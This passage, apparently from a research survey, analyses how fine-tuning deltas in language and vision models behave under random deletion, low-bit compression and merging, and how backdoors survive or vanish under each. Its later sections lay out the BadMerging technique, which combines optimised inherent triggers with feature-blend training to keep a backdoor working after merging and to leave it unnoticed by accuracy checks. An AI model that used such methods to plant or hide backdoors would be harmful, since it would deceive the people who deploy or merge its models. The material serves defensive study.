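A factor somewhat below the standard 1/(1−p) gives a smaller error, because it amplifies the random variation less. For a single output, the multiplier with the smallest average squared error is:

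best multiplier = 1 / ((1−p) + p/N)

With 4,096 equal contributions and a 99% drop rate, the best multiplier is about 98, close to the standard 100. With 16 contributions and a 90% drop rate, it is 6.4 rather than the standard 10, and using it lowers the typical error from 75% to 60%. With one contribution, the best multiplier is 1, because rescaling can't recover a deleted weight and only makes a surviving one too large.

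This is consistent with the tuned factors that Deng and colleagues found for BERT at a 99% drop rate, which were about 56 on CoLA and 30 on SST-2. In the single-output formula, these factors give effective numbers of about 124 and 43. The numbers are only suggestive because the formula describes one output rather than a whole network, but they fit with the useful change being spread much less evenly than in the 4,096-weight example.

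### What deletion does to the loss

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, based on the model's loss, in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*. They approximate an edit's effect on the loss by multiplying the change it makes to each weight by that weight's gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises with the weight, and adding up the products. Let G be the sum of delta × gradient over all the weights. Deleting a fraction p of the delta removes about pG. The surviving entries account for about (1−p)G, and rescaling increases each of them by p/(1−p) of its value, which adds back about pG. The two effects roughly cancel, so the loss should barely change.

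This also depends on averaging over many weights. Tang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with a gentler edit, which multiplies some entries of the delta by k and rescales the others to compensate. They chose the entries at random, by the sign of the delta, or by the sign of delta × gradient. The GSM8K scores were:

| How the entries were chosen | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
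| At random | 76.35 | 76.19 | 75.89 |
| By sign of delta | 74.15 | 76.04 | 75.59 |
| By sign of delta × gradient | 0.0 | 26.76 | 0.15 |

A 10% adjustment ruined the model when all the small errors affected the loss in the same direction. A model's tolerance of random deletion is therefore no evidence that it will tolerate deliberate changes.

The theory also doesn't explain why the score fell to almost zero at k = 1.1. The sum of products is negative there, so the approximation predicts a lower loss. For random deletion, the approximation gives zero at every drop rate, so it can't predict when deletion will fail.

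To predict failure, Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, adds the next term of the expansion, which depends on the squares of the errors. The damage here is the change in the model's probabilities for the next token (roughly, the next word), as a share of the change that fine-tuning made:

relative damage ≈ p / ((1−p)ρ)

Shiromani finds ρ by comparing the delta with copies whose entries have the same magnitudes but random signs. The ratio ρ is how much more the real delta changes the model's predictions than these copies do. For one linear output, ρ is the effective number N, and the formula is the square of the relative error derived above.

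Shiromani tested the formula on six public deltas. For a delta from reinforcement learning, with ρ = 474, the formula predicted damage of 0.2%, 1.9% and 21% at drop rates of 50%, 90% and 99%, and the measured damage was 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with ρ = 18.4, it predicted 49% damage at a 90% drop rate, and the measured damage was 53%. Predictions below about 50% were within roughly a factor of two of the measurements, but larger predictions were unreliable.

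For damage of at most 10%, the formula gives a maximum drop rate of about 98% for a delta with ρ = 474, but only 33% for one with ρ = 5. At a 90% drop rate, deltas like those from supervised fine-tuning, with ρ below about 6, have failed by this measure, yet Yu and colleagues' supervised models mostly kept their benchmark scores. These results come from different models, but they also use different measures, and a model's probabilities can shift considerably before its final answers change.

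### Where the argument is weak

Reliable survival implies that many weights contribute, but a behaviour can depend on many weights and still fail the test if their contributions have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Suppose 4,096 weights each contribute one unit, with 2,112 contributions positive and 1,984 negative. The net change is 128 units, so N is only 4 and the typical error at a 90% drop rate is 150%, even though all 4,096 weights contribute.

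The calculation also assumes independent errors. If a method deleted weights in blocks of 64, the 4,096 equal contributions would behave like 64, and the typical error at 90% deletion would rise from 4.7% to 37.5%. Deng and colleagues tried a milder version in BERT, keeping delta entries only within a random 5% of the input dimensions. At the same overall drop rate of 99%, and with a tuned scaling factor, the CoLA score was 39, compared with 49 for ordinary random deletion. Even ordinary random deletion produces related errors from one word to the next, because the same damaged weights process every word.

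The nonlinear operations between linear layers can turn errors that average zero into a consistent bias. One common operation replaces negative numbers with zero. If the correct input is 0 and deletion makes it +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output should be 0 but averages 0.5, and later layers receive this biased output. Whole-network measurements like Shiromani's include these effects, and the formula was less accurate for a large delta. In a reasoning model whose weights had moved by 12% of their overall magnitude, deleting only half of the delta did 2.1 times the predicted damage.

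However, Shiromani measures predictions on fixed text, whereas a model that writes its own text must continue from any mistakes it makes. If deletion gave each word an independent 0.1% chance of sending a solution wrong, a 500-word solution would go wrong about 39% of the time. A classifier makes only one decision per input, so the same error rate would affect only 0.1% of its answers.

### A diffuse backdoor and a concentrated one

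Imagine a backdoor like Khilar's, in which a trigger phrase makes the model agree with wrong suggestions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the phrase works by raising one output in one layer, and that the model agrees whenever the output rises by at least half of the amount that training produced. In a diffuse version of this backdoor, 4,096 weights contribute equally to the rise. In a concentrated version, one weight produces all of it. The table shows how often the backdoor would survive drop and rescale:

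| Contributing weights | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |
| 16 | 99% | 81% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

A tester who deleted 90% of the delta would find the diffuse backdoor intact in practically every draw. The concentrated backdoor would disappear in nine draws out of ten, and in the tenth it would be ten times too strong, which might also disrupt the model's normal answers. Its attack success rate would average about 10%, but the tester should report each draw separately because the backdoor either works or fails in each one.

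The middle row shows why a single draw is unreliable. A backdoor that depends on only 16 weights usually survives 90% deletion, because one surviving weight, multiplied by ten, is enough to pass the threshold. Several draws at higher drop rates would distinguish this backdoor from the diffuse one.

If the backdoor disappears, it may have been concentrated in a few contributions, or it may have depended on many that mostly cancel. One way to tell is to keep only the few largest contributions on triggered inputs. A concentrated backdoor would survive this, but one that depends on a small imbalance among thousands of contributions probably wouldn't. Both tests require a known trigger, because the attack success rate can't be measured without one.

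A full model can concentrate what it has learned in a few weights. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reproduces a case in which deleting a single weight makes the language model OLMo-1B collapse. That weight belongs to the full model, however, not to a delta.

A weight change can be spread across many weights and still have low rank. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes an editing method called ROME, which replaces a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a single weight matrix. If such an edit responds to a pattern across 4,096 inputs, with strengths that follow a bell curve, its effective number is about 1,365 when the input matches the pattern. The typical error at a 90% drop rate is then about 8%, so a backdoor of this form would probably survive random deletion even though its rank is only one.

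## Measuring a delta in rank and bits

Even a rank-one edit can survive random deletion, so deletion experiments can't show how small a delta a behaviour needs. Some researchers have measured this more directly by training only a handful of numbers and checking whether the model still learns the behaviour. Others train normally, compress the finished delta and check how much of the behaviour is left. The two methods can give sizes that differ by a factor of tens of thousands, because normal training may produce a far larger delta than the behaviour needs.

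### Training in a random subspace

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a few random directions:

fine-tuned weights = base weights + t₁ × direction₁ + … + t_d × direction_d

Each direction is a fixed list of random numbers, one for every weight in the model. Training adjusts only the multipliers t₁ to t_d. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the score it gets from ordinary fine-tuning.

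RoBERTa-Large has more than 300 million weights, but it needed only 207 multipliers to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for a similar task with about 100 times as many training examples. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second.

The 207 multipliers take up about 830 bytes at four bytes each, and a random seed is enough to regenerate the directions. The delta is therefore tiny in bits, although it is about as large as possible by count and rank.

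Directions chosen to suit the task would probably do better than random ones, so these figures are upper limits. But the 90% threshold is lenient because it applies to the score rather than to the improvement over guessing. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%. Guessing gives 50%, so meeting the threshold takes only about three quarters of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

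Aghajanyan and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell steadily as they pretrained a base model for longer, and that it was usually lower in larger models. A task's intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the base model, because fine-tuning has less to add when the model can already do more.

### Learning from thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a less arbitrary set of directions. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices of decreasing strength, known as its singular directions. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix in the base model and trains only how to recombine them:

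change to each matrix = U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two singular directions and their strengths. The P matrices are fixed, random two-by-two matrices. Training adjusts only v₁ to v_u, whose values can be shared across all the weight matrices.

Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes. The update they produce has a rank of at most two in each matrix but changes weights throughout the network.

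Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning in the same space. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, whereas reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. The paper attributes this to supervised fine-tuning training the model to fit every word of an example solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per sampled answer, but that bit depends only on whether the answer is correct.

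The 26 bytes may not hold much mathematics. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems, they took its untrained GSM8K score of 88.2% from another paper, and training 13 numbers raised the score to 91.8%. The 12-point difference between the two untrained scores suggests that much of the first gain came from the prompt or the format of the answers. The gains on harder benchmarks were larger. Averaged over six tests, training 13 numbers produced 66% of the improvement from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. But those percentages also depend on the untrained scores from the other paper.

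An independent test by Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, covered ten models. It compared reinforcement learning with a search that tries out settings of the numbers directly. These are the search's GSM8K results with two trained numbers:

| Model | Untrained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.5 | +27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.8 | +12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | +1.6 |
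| Mistral-7B | 22.4 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 | −0.9 |

The largest gain came from a model that tends to get stuck repeating itself, so the two numbers may mostly have stopped the repetition. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used for the 26-byte result, Morris and colleagues reported a gain of about four points on GSM8K from training one number. Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to four numbers in the same model on harder problems and found no gain. A very small update can clearly bring out something the base model nearly does already, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the test.

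Larger adapters give steadier results. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems to imitate a reinforcement-learned model matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and this held for all four pairs of models tested. Yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates average over 99% of full rank. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a delta's rank can be far higher than its behaviour requires.

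### One bit per weight

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compresses a finished delta instead of restricting training. It replaces every entry with its sign, multiplied by a single scaling factor for the whole matrix. The factor starts as the average absolute value of the matrix's entries. A short training run on 800 passages of web text then tunes it so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the original fine-tuned model.

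They compared this with keeping only the strongest singular directions of the delta. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-128 approximation at 16 bits per number takes up exactly as much space as one bit per entry. The scores are for Llama 2-7B Chat:

| Version | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.57 | 38.96 |
| Fine-tuned model | 22.74 | 45.32 |
| One bit, average scale | 18.27 | 41.10 |
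| One bit, tuned scale | 20.24 | 44.95 |
| Rank 128, untuned | 17.82 | 43.90 |
| Rank 128, tuned | 11.83 | 43.32 |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss from BitDelta as minimal, and the final scores are close to the originals. But the one-bit delta kept 94% of the gain from fine-tuning on TruthfulQA and only 73% on GSM8K. A 13B Wizard model kept about 96% of its GSM8K gain.

The signs work well partly because they preserve much of the delta's direction. If the entries follow a bell curve, the sign-only copy has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original, and its average squared error is 36% of the average squared entry. Dropping 90% of the entries and rescaling the rest raises that error to 900%. It also needs more storage, because keeping a tenth of the entries at 16 bits each takes an average of 1.6 bits per entry, compared with one bit for a sign.

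One bit per weight still takes roughly 0.8 gigabytes for a 7B model, and it wasn't enough for the heavily trained models that Li and colleagues tested. When they increased the amount of training data, the average singular value of the delta grew sevenfold, much more than the average entry did. This suggests that longer training also spreads the change more evenly over many directions, which makes low-rank approximation harder.

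### The behavioural rate

David and colleagues compressed LoRA adapters by different amounts to find out how many bits a trained behaviour needs. They looked for the behavioural rate, the smallest size that keeps 90% of the gain. This is a stricter test than intrinsic dimension because it counts only improvement over the base model.

Most of their adapters had rank 16 and covered all the attention and MLP matrices, which are the two main kinds of layer in a language model. The procedure has four steps:

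1. Train the adapter once.
2. Round the numbers in each row of its two thin matrices to a few levels. At one bit, each number becomes plus or minus a shared value.
3. To go below one bit per value, first remove some rank directions, meaning a column of one thin matrix and the matching row of the other.
4. Save the result with everything needed to decode it, load it back into the base model, and test it without retraining.

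The rate is the size of the saved file divided by the number of values in the original adapter. Here is how several codes performed on Mistral-7B, where fine-tuning had raised GSM8K accuracy by 61.5 points:

| Code | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.314 | 98.6% |
| Uniform, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.563 | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, keeps every row | 1.03 | 0.561 | 85.9% |
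| Adaptive, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.537 | 2.6% |
| Rounds small values to zero | 0.63 | 0.881 | 61.1% |

The adaptive code that could drop rows set its precision to minimize the weight error. Its error was lower than that of the uniform one-bit code, but it kept only 3% of the gain, compared with 86% for the uniform code. It saved space by deleting rows that contributed little to the total error but mattered a great deal to the behaviour. The code with by far the largest error kept 61% of the gain.

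The difference comes from how each measure adds up the errors. Weight error treats every direction alike. Near a well-trained adapter, the damage to behaviour is closer to

damage ≈ ½ × (h₁e₁² + h₂e₂² + …)

where e is the error in each direction and h is how sharply performance falls in that direction. A small error where h is large can do more harm than a large error where h is close to zero. Location in the network matters too. At the same total size, saving bits in the last third of the layers did the most damage, although the adapter's changes were about equally large throughout.

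### The same data, different base models

David and colleagues fine-tuned seven base models on the same three datasets. Keeping 90% of the mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the same model with extra mathematical training. Labelling items in financial reports took the fewest bits per value on six models, but mathematics took fewer on Qwen2.5-7B.

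A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with a rows and b columns has 16 × (a + b) values. Over all the adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, that comes to about 40.4 million values. This count agrees with the size of one of the paper's files, which takes up 2.63 megabytes at 0.52 bits per value. The adapter takes up about 2.1 megabytes at 0.41 bits per value, about 5.2 megabytes at 1.03 bits, and about 81 megabytes uncompressed at 16 bits.

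Even 2.1 megabytes is some 80,000 times the size of Morris and colleagues' 26-byte update. The comparison is rough, since one experiment measured how well the model predicts written solutions and the other measured whether its final answers were correct. But the main difference is that a compressor must work with the delta that training produced and can't search for a different, much shorter one that gives similar answers.

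The amount of information in the training data doesn't determine the rate either. David and colleagues taught a model 128 arbitrary pairings of items with labels, and varied the information in the pairings from 4 to 512 bits by changing the rule that generated the labels. The behavioural rates didn't simply track the number of bits. With ordinary data, the rate rose with the number of distinct examples when the total amount of training stayed fixed, and fell when the model trained 16 times longer on the same examples.

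They also tried to predict the rate before training from the spread of the changes that the training examples would produce. The predictions ranked datasets well on Mistral-7B (correlation 0.92) and fairly well on Qwen2.5-7B (0.59), but on three further sets of tests the correlations were between −0.4 and 0.1.

### How far an update can shrink

Once the adapter exists, a simple measurement predicts its rate well. Multiply the whole update by a number α between 0 and 1, and find the smallest α that keeps 90% of the gain. Call this α₉₀. The other quantity needed is γ, the share of the update's strength, along its original direction, that remains after one-bit coding. Then:

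behavioural rate ≈ α₉₀ / γ

Keeping a fraction p of the rank directions at one bit each takes about p bits per value and affects behaviour much as multiplying the update by pγ would. The gain therefore drops to 90% when pγ = α₉₀, or p = α₉₀/γ. If an update keeps 90% of its gain when scaled to 0.2 of its strength, and γ is 0.4, the rate should be about 0.5 bits per value.

David and colleagues settled on the rule using six adapters, then checked it against 42 adapters from five other base models, where the typical error was 0.068 bits per value. They had already measured the rates for these 42 when they formulated the rule, so it still needs a test on new adapters. It also applies only to this type of compression.

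In merging, α is the merging coefficient, so an adapter with a low behavioural rate should keep working at a low coefficient, at least when no other deltas interfere. If the entries of a matrix follow a bell curve, one-bit coding of that matrix gives a γ of 2/π, or about 0.64. An adapter multiplies two coded matrices, so under the same assumption its γ would be about 0.41. The mathematics gain on Qwen2.5-7B would then survive scaling to about 0.17, which is roughly the scaling in an average of six models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit would be about 0.42, so the gain would not survive even an average of three models.

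### When compression repairs a model

Compression can improve a fine-tuned model. David and colleagues corrupted a set of math problems by pairing each question with the worked solution to a different one, while keeping the question's own correct final answer. Training on this data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they removed half of the adapter's rank directions and coded the rest at one bit, accuracy rose to 82.9%, which is above the base model and close to the 83.2% scored by an adapter trained on clean data.

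Milder compression had much less effect. The table shows GSM8K accuracy when they coded the whole adapter without removing any directions:

| Model | Training data | Uncompressed | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean | 83.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Corrupted | 23.7 | 23.2 | 27.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 73.2 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Corrupted | 19.8 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 34.7 |
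| Mistral-7B | Clean | 68.9 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Corrupted | 15.7 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 24.2 |

At two bits, the harm was intact in all three models. At one bit, much of it disappeared from Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama and Mistral remained badly damaged.

The researchers split the corrupted updates into their 16 singular directions and tested every consecutive run to locate the harm. The leading directions caused most of it, the middle ones helped, and the last few had little effect. But removing only the strongest direction from Qwen2.5-7B's adapter raised accuracy to just 30.9%, so the harm wasn't confined to that direction.

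The strength of each direction matters as well. The strongest direction alone gave 42.8% accuracy at 16 bits per value and 83.2% at one bit. Most of this difference comes from shrinkage, because scaling down the 16-bit version recovered most of the accuracy. A simple approximation shows how this can happen:

performance at strength α ≈ base performance + gα − ½hα²

Here g is the initial benefit of moving in a direction, and h is how quickly that benefit turns into harm. Performance peaks at α = g/h. If the peak comes well before full strength, training has overshot, and a weaker version of the update can perform better than both the base model and the full update.

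The harmful and useful parts of a delta can therefore compress differently, which a single rate for the whole adapter hides. A tester who compressed the corrupted Qwen2.5-7B adapter to half a bit per value would conclude that its training had been beneficial, but at two bits per value would find the adapter badly damaged.

The experiment didn't include a backdoor, and there's no good reason to expect one to behave the same way. The corrupted solutions harmed answers to ordinary questions, whereas a backdoor doesn't affect those answers, and an attacker can train it until it works reliably. Compression might remove either the backdoor or the useful skill first. To find out, someone would have to measure the attack success rate at each level of compression.

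### Compressibility as complexity

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects compression to the shape of the loss around a trained model. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region. As ε gets smaller, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Singling out one such region takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving ε adds about λ bits.

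Suppose a model has two weights and its excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The acceptable region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is just w₁², the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. The second weight can then take any value, so describing it takes no bits. In general, λ is half the number of weights when every weight matters separately, and lower when some are redundant.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of grid levels needed to keep the loss increase below 0.5 rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels, rather than the number itself, rises linearly with λ, but the two relationships look alike over a narrow range.

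These results concern whole models, and Urdshals and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a model's complexity relates to the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning it. The tolerance is also coarse, since a loss increase of 0.5 typically cuts the probability of the correct next token by about 40%. A backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in ordinary text adds practically nothing to the average loss, so a measure based on that average could miss it.

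### How much an adapter can hold

The behavioural rate measures how much of an adapter a behaviour needs, whereas Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can hold in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. One sequence doesn't help to predict another, so any improvement in predicting a sequence must come from memorising it.

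On a model with 2.2 million weights, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable value, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At about the same number of trainable values, adapters on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per value, while those on the attention layers stored 2.03. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per value, and those figures were still rising when training stopped.

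At two bits per value, a rank-16 adapter on a 7B model could hold about 10 megabytes. Keeping 90% of the mathematics gain on Qwen2.5-7B took about 2.1 megabytes, roughly a fifth of that capacity. The true share may be smaller, because better compression would reduce the space the gain needs and longer training would probably increase the adapter's capacity. Tan and colleagues didn't test models as large as 7B, but if their results carry over, an adapter has plenty of room for things unrelated to its advertised task.

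*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that the number of bits an adapter stores limits how much it can improve predictions. Adapters that stored 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits improved predictions by 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits. The improvement can exceed the stored bits by at most 0.37 bits, an allowance for correcting the base model's initial expectations. That allowance could be much larger for a pretrained model that can do the mathematics but tends to answer in the wrong style, which may explain how 26 bytes can raise a test score so much.

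Random data doesn't benefit from the base model's knowledge in this way. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a network with random weights and to a pretrained one, letting training adjust the overall scale of the outputs in both cases. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per value on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one. So a better base model can reduce the number of bits needed to add a useful behaviour without reducing the number needed to store arbitrary information.

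In the same study, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reached about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition using the same small adapter. But supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while reinforcement learning stored about 57.

The gap was wider for secrets planted in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a made-up user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in these codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a code correctly and so received almost no reward. Supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a random eight-digit number when the number appeared once in the data, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times.

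The link between trigger and response in Khilar's backdoor is as arbitrary as these secrets, but the response, agreeing with a wrong suggestion, is probably easy to produce. Reinforcement learning could therefore reward agreement whenever the trigger is present, and might install that backdoor even though it couldn't store a random code.

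## Backdoored models merged with clean ones

When somebody merges a backdoored model with clean ones, the merging coefficient shrinks everything in its delta, including the part that carries the backdoor. Ordinary backdoors seldom survive this dilution. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, measured the effect in CLIP image classifiers. They fine-tuned one copy on CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, and trained it to answer with one particular class whenever a small patch appeared in the picture. Then they merged it with five clean copies, fine-tuned on cars, pets, traffic signs, satellite photographs and scenes. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

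| Backdoor method | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 28.3 |

Task arithmetic multiplied every weight change by 0.3. RegMean and AdaMerging calculate their coefficients from data, and AdaMerging calculates a separate one for each layer. Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that attack success rates were below 20% after merging. Most were, and the exceptions all come from Dynamic Backdoor, which adjusts the trigger patch during training instead of fixing it in advance.

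The backdoor failed at a coefficient of 0.3 because it was too weak, and the clean deltas probably did little to counteract it. Deltas from different tasks were nearly at right angles (their average cosine similarity was 0.042), so they mostly neither cancelled nor reinforced one another. When the researchers raised the backdoored model's coefficient to 1 and kept the clean deltas in place, the network's internal features for triggered pictures again clustered in the region of the attacker's class.

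### An example with a threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. On one picture containing the trigger, the correct class would lead the attacker's class by 4 points without the backdoor. The full backdoor adds 10 points to the attacker's class, so the attack succeeds. At a merging coefficient of 0.3, the backdoor adds only 3 points, so the correct class still leads by 1. The merged model gives the same answer as a clean model, even though the backdoor has closed most of the gap between the two classes.

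Now suppose that the trigger would already move the model 2 points towards the attacker's class without any backdoor training. The total is then 2 + 3 = 5 points, and the attack succeeds. In general, it succeeds when

s + λb > m

where s is the trigger's effect without the backdoor, b is the effect of the full backdoor, λ is the merging coefficient and m is the margin to overcome. The coefficient must therefore exceed (m − s)/b, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In a plain average, the first backdoor survives merging with one clean model but not with two. The second survives merging with three.

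An attack success rate covers many inputs, each with its own margin. A push of 3 points changes the answer only for inputs with margins below 3, so measured rates can fall gradually even though each answer either changes or doesn't.

The example also assumes that the backdoor's effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, which may not be true. If fine-tuning had to build a trigger detector in one layer and a response to it in a later layer, merging would weaken both. The effect would then be proportional to the square of the coefficient, so at 0.3 the backdoor would add only 0.9 points.

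### Why deletion and dilution are different tests

Drop and rescale removes most of a delta but multiplies the rest so that the expected effect stays the same. Merging keeps every entry and weakens all of them. For a backdoor that adds 10 points in total, the results would be:

| Where the effect comes from | After 90% deletion, with rescaling | After merging at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 equal contributions | about 10, with a typical error of 0.5 | 3 |
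| One weight | 0 in nine draws out of ten, 100 in the tenth | 3 |

The typical error comes from the variance formula for random deletion. With a margin of 4, only the diffuse backdoor reliably survives deletion, and neither the diffuse nor the concentrated backdoor survives merging. If a backdoor concentrated in a single weight added 50 points, it would survive merging at a coefficient of 0.1, but 90% deletion would still remove it nine times out of ten.

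So deletion tests how widely the effect is spread over the weights, while dilution tests how far the weight changes can be scaled down before the effect is lost. David and colleagues measured something related to the second property when they looked for the smallest scale at which an adapter kept 90% of its gain. Deletion without rescaling tests both properties at once.

### Merging as a remedy

If merging weakens backdoors, a user could merge a suspect model with others on purpose. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this by averaging BERT classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive. They planted five kinds of backdoor, each in its own model. The table shows attack success rates for three of them:

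| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models and a clean one | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |

The last column matters because a clean classifier sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake, especially when the trigger rewrites much of the text. Two thirds of the 32% rate after merging would occur even without a backdoor, so that rate overstates how well the backdoor still works. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

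Merging doesn't need a clean model to weaken a backdoor. Averaging only the five backdoored models cut the rare-word attack's success rate to 17.3%, because each backdoor was present in one model and so kept a fifth of its strength. When all six models were merged, the rate was 7.0% in Llama 2-7B and 5.0% in Mistral-7B.

It does need enough partners, and suitable ones. Arora and colleagues also merged the backdoored film-review model with clean models trained on reviews from other sources:

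| Clean models added | Weight of the backdoored model | Rare words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8 | 72.9 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 23.9 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 30.5 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8 | 10.5 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| All three | 1/4 | 13.1 | 5.1 |

The backdoor succeeds less often as the backdoored model's share of the merge shrinks. But at a share of one half, the inserted sentence succeeded 24% to 99% of the time, so the share alone can't explain the success rate. The clean models here all do the same task as the backdoored one, and their deltas can widen the margin m by strengthening the correct answer, presumably some more than others.

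The length of training mattered too. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean model for three, the merged model's attack success rate was 67.3%, well above the other combinations. Longer training probably made the backdoor stronger relative to the clean delta. The share of poisoned examples mattered much less. For the synonym trigger, the rate after merging was 26.8% with 1% of the training data poisoned and 32.0% with 20% poisoned.

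These attackers didn't expect anyone to merge their models, but an attacker who does expect it can aim for a larger s or b.

### Triggers that work at both ends

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, BadMerging, starts by raising s. At a coefficient of 0, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker, so only the trigger can have any effect. At a coefficient of 1, the trained backdoor dominates. A trigger that works at both coefficients should have a good chance of working at those in between.

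For the lower end, the attacker optimises the trigger against the base model to produce an inherent trigger, one that has some effect before any backdoor is present. The attacker can't see the other models in the merge, but the base model is a reasonable substitute because those models' deltas are nearly orthogonal to the attacker's. Pawlak and colleagues report that the leading attacks on merging all rely on inherent triggers.

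For the upper end, the attacker uses this trigger to train the backdoor in the usual way. A trigger that works at 0 and at 1 can fail at 0.3, because the boundary between two classes may curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained the model on blends of the internal features from the two ends, so that it would assign intermediate points to the attacker's class too.

They tested each half of the attack separately, again with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task:

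| Version | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger only | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 |
| Backdoor training only | 100 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Both | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 |

Under task arithmetic, the two halves scored 18% and 22% alone and 98% together. A threshold explains this well, as in the earlier example, where neither 2 points nor 3 points overcomes a margin of 4 but their sum does.

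In the first row, fine-tuning on CIFAR100 had almost removed the optimised trigger's effect, but merging restored part of it by moving the weights back towards the base model. The recovery was largest under TIES-Merging and RegMean, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those methods staying closest to the base model.

The complete attack still scored 92.5% when the merge contained eight models. This test was milder than averaging eight models, because task arithmetic kept the coefficient at 0.3 regardless of the number of models. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so a user who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice the backdoor.

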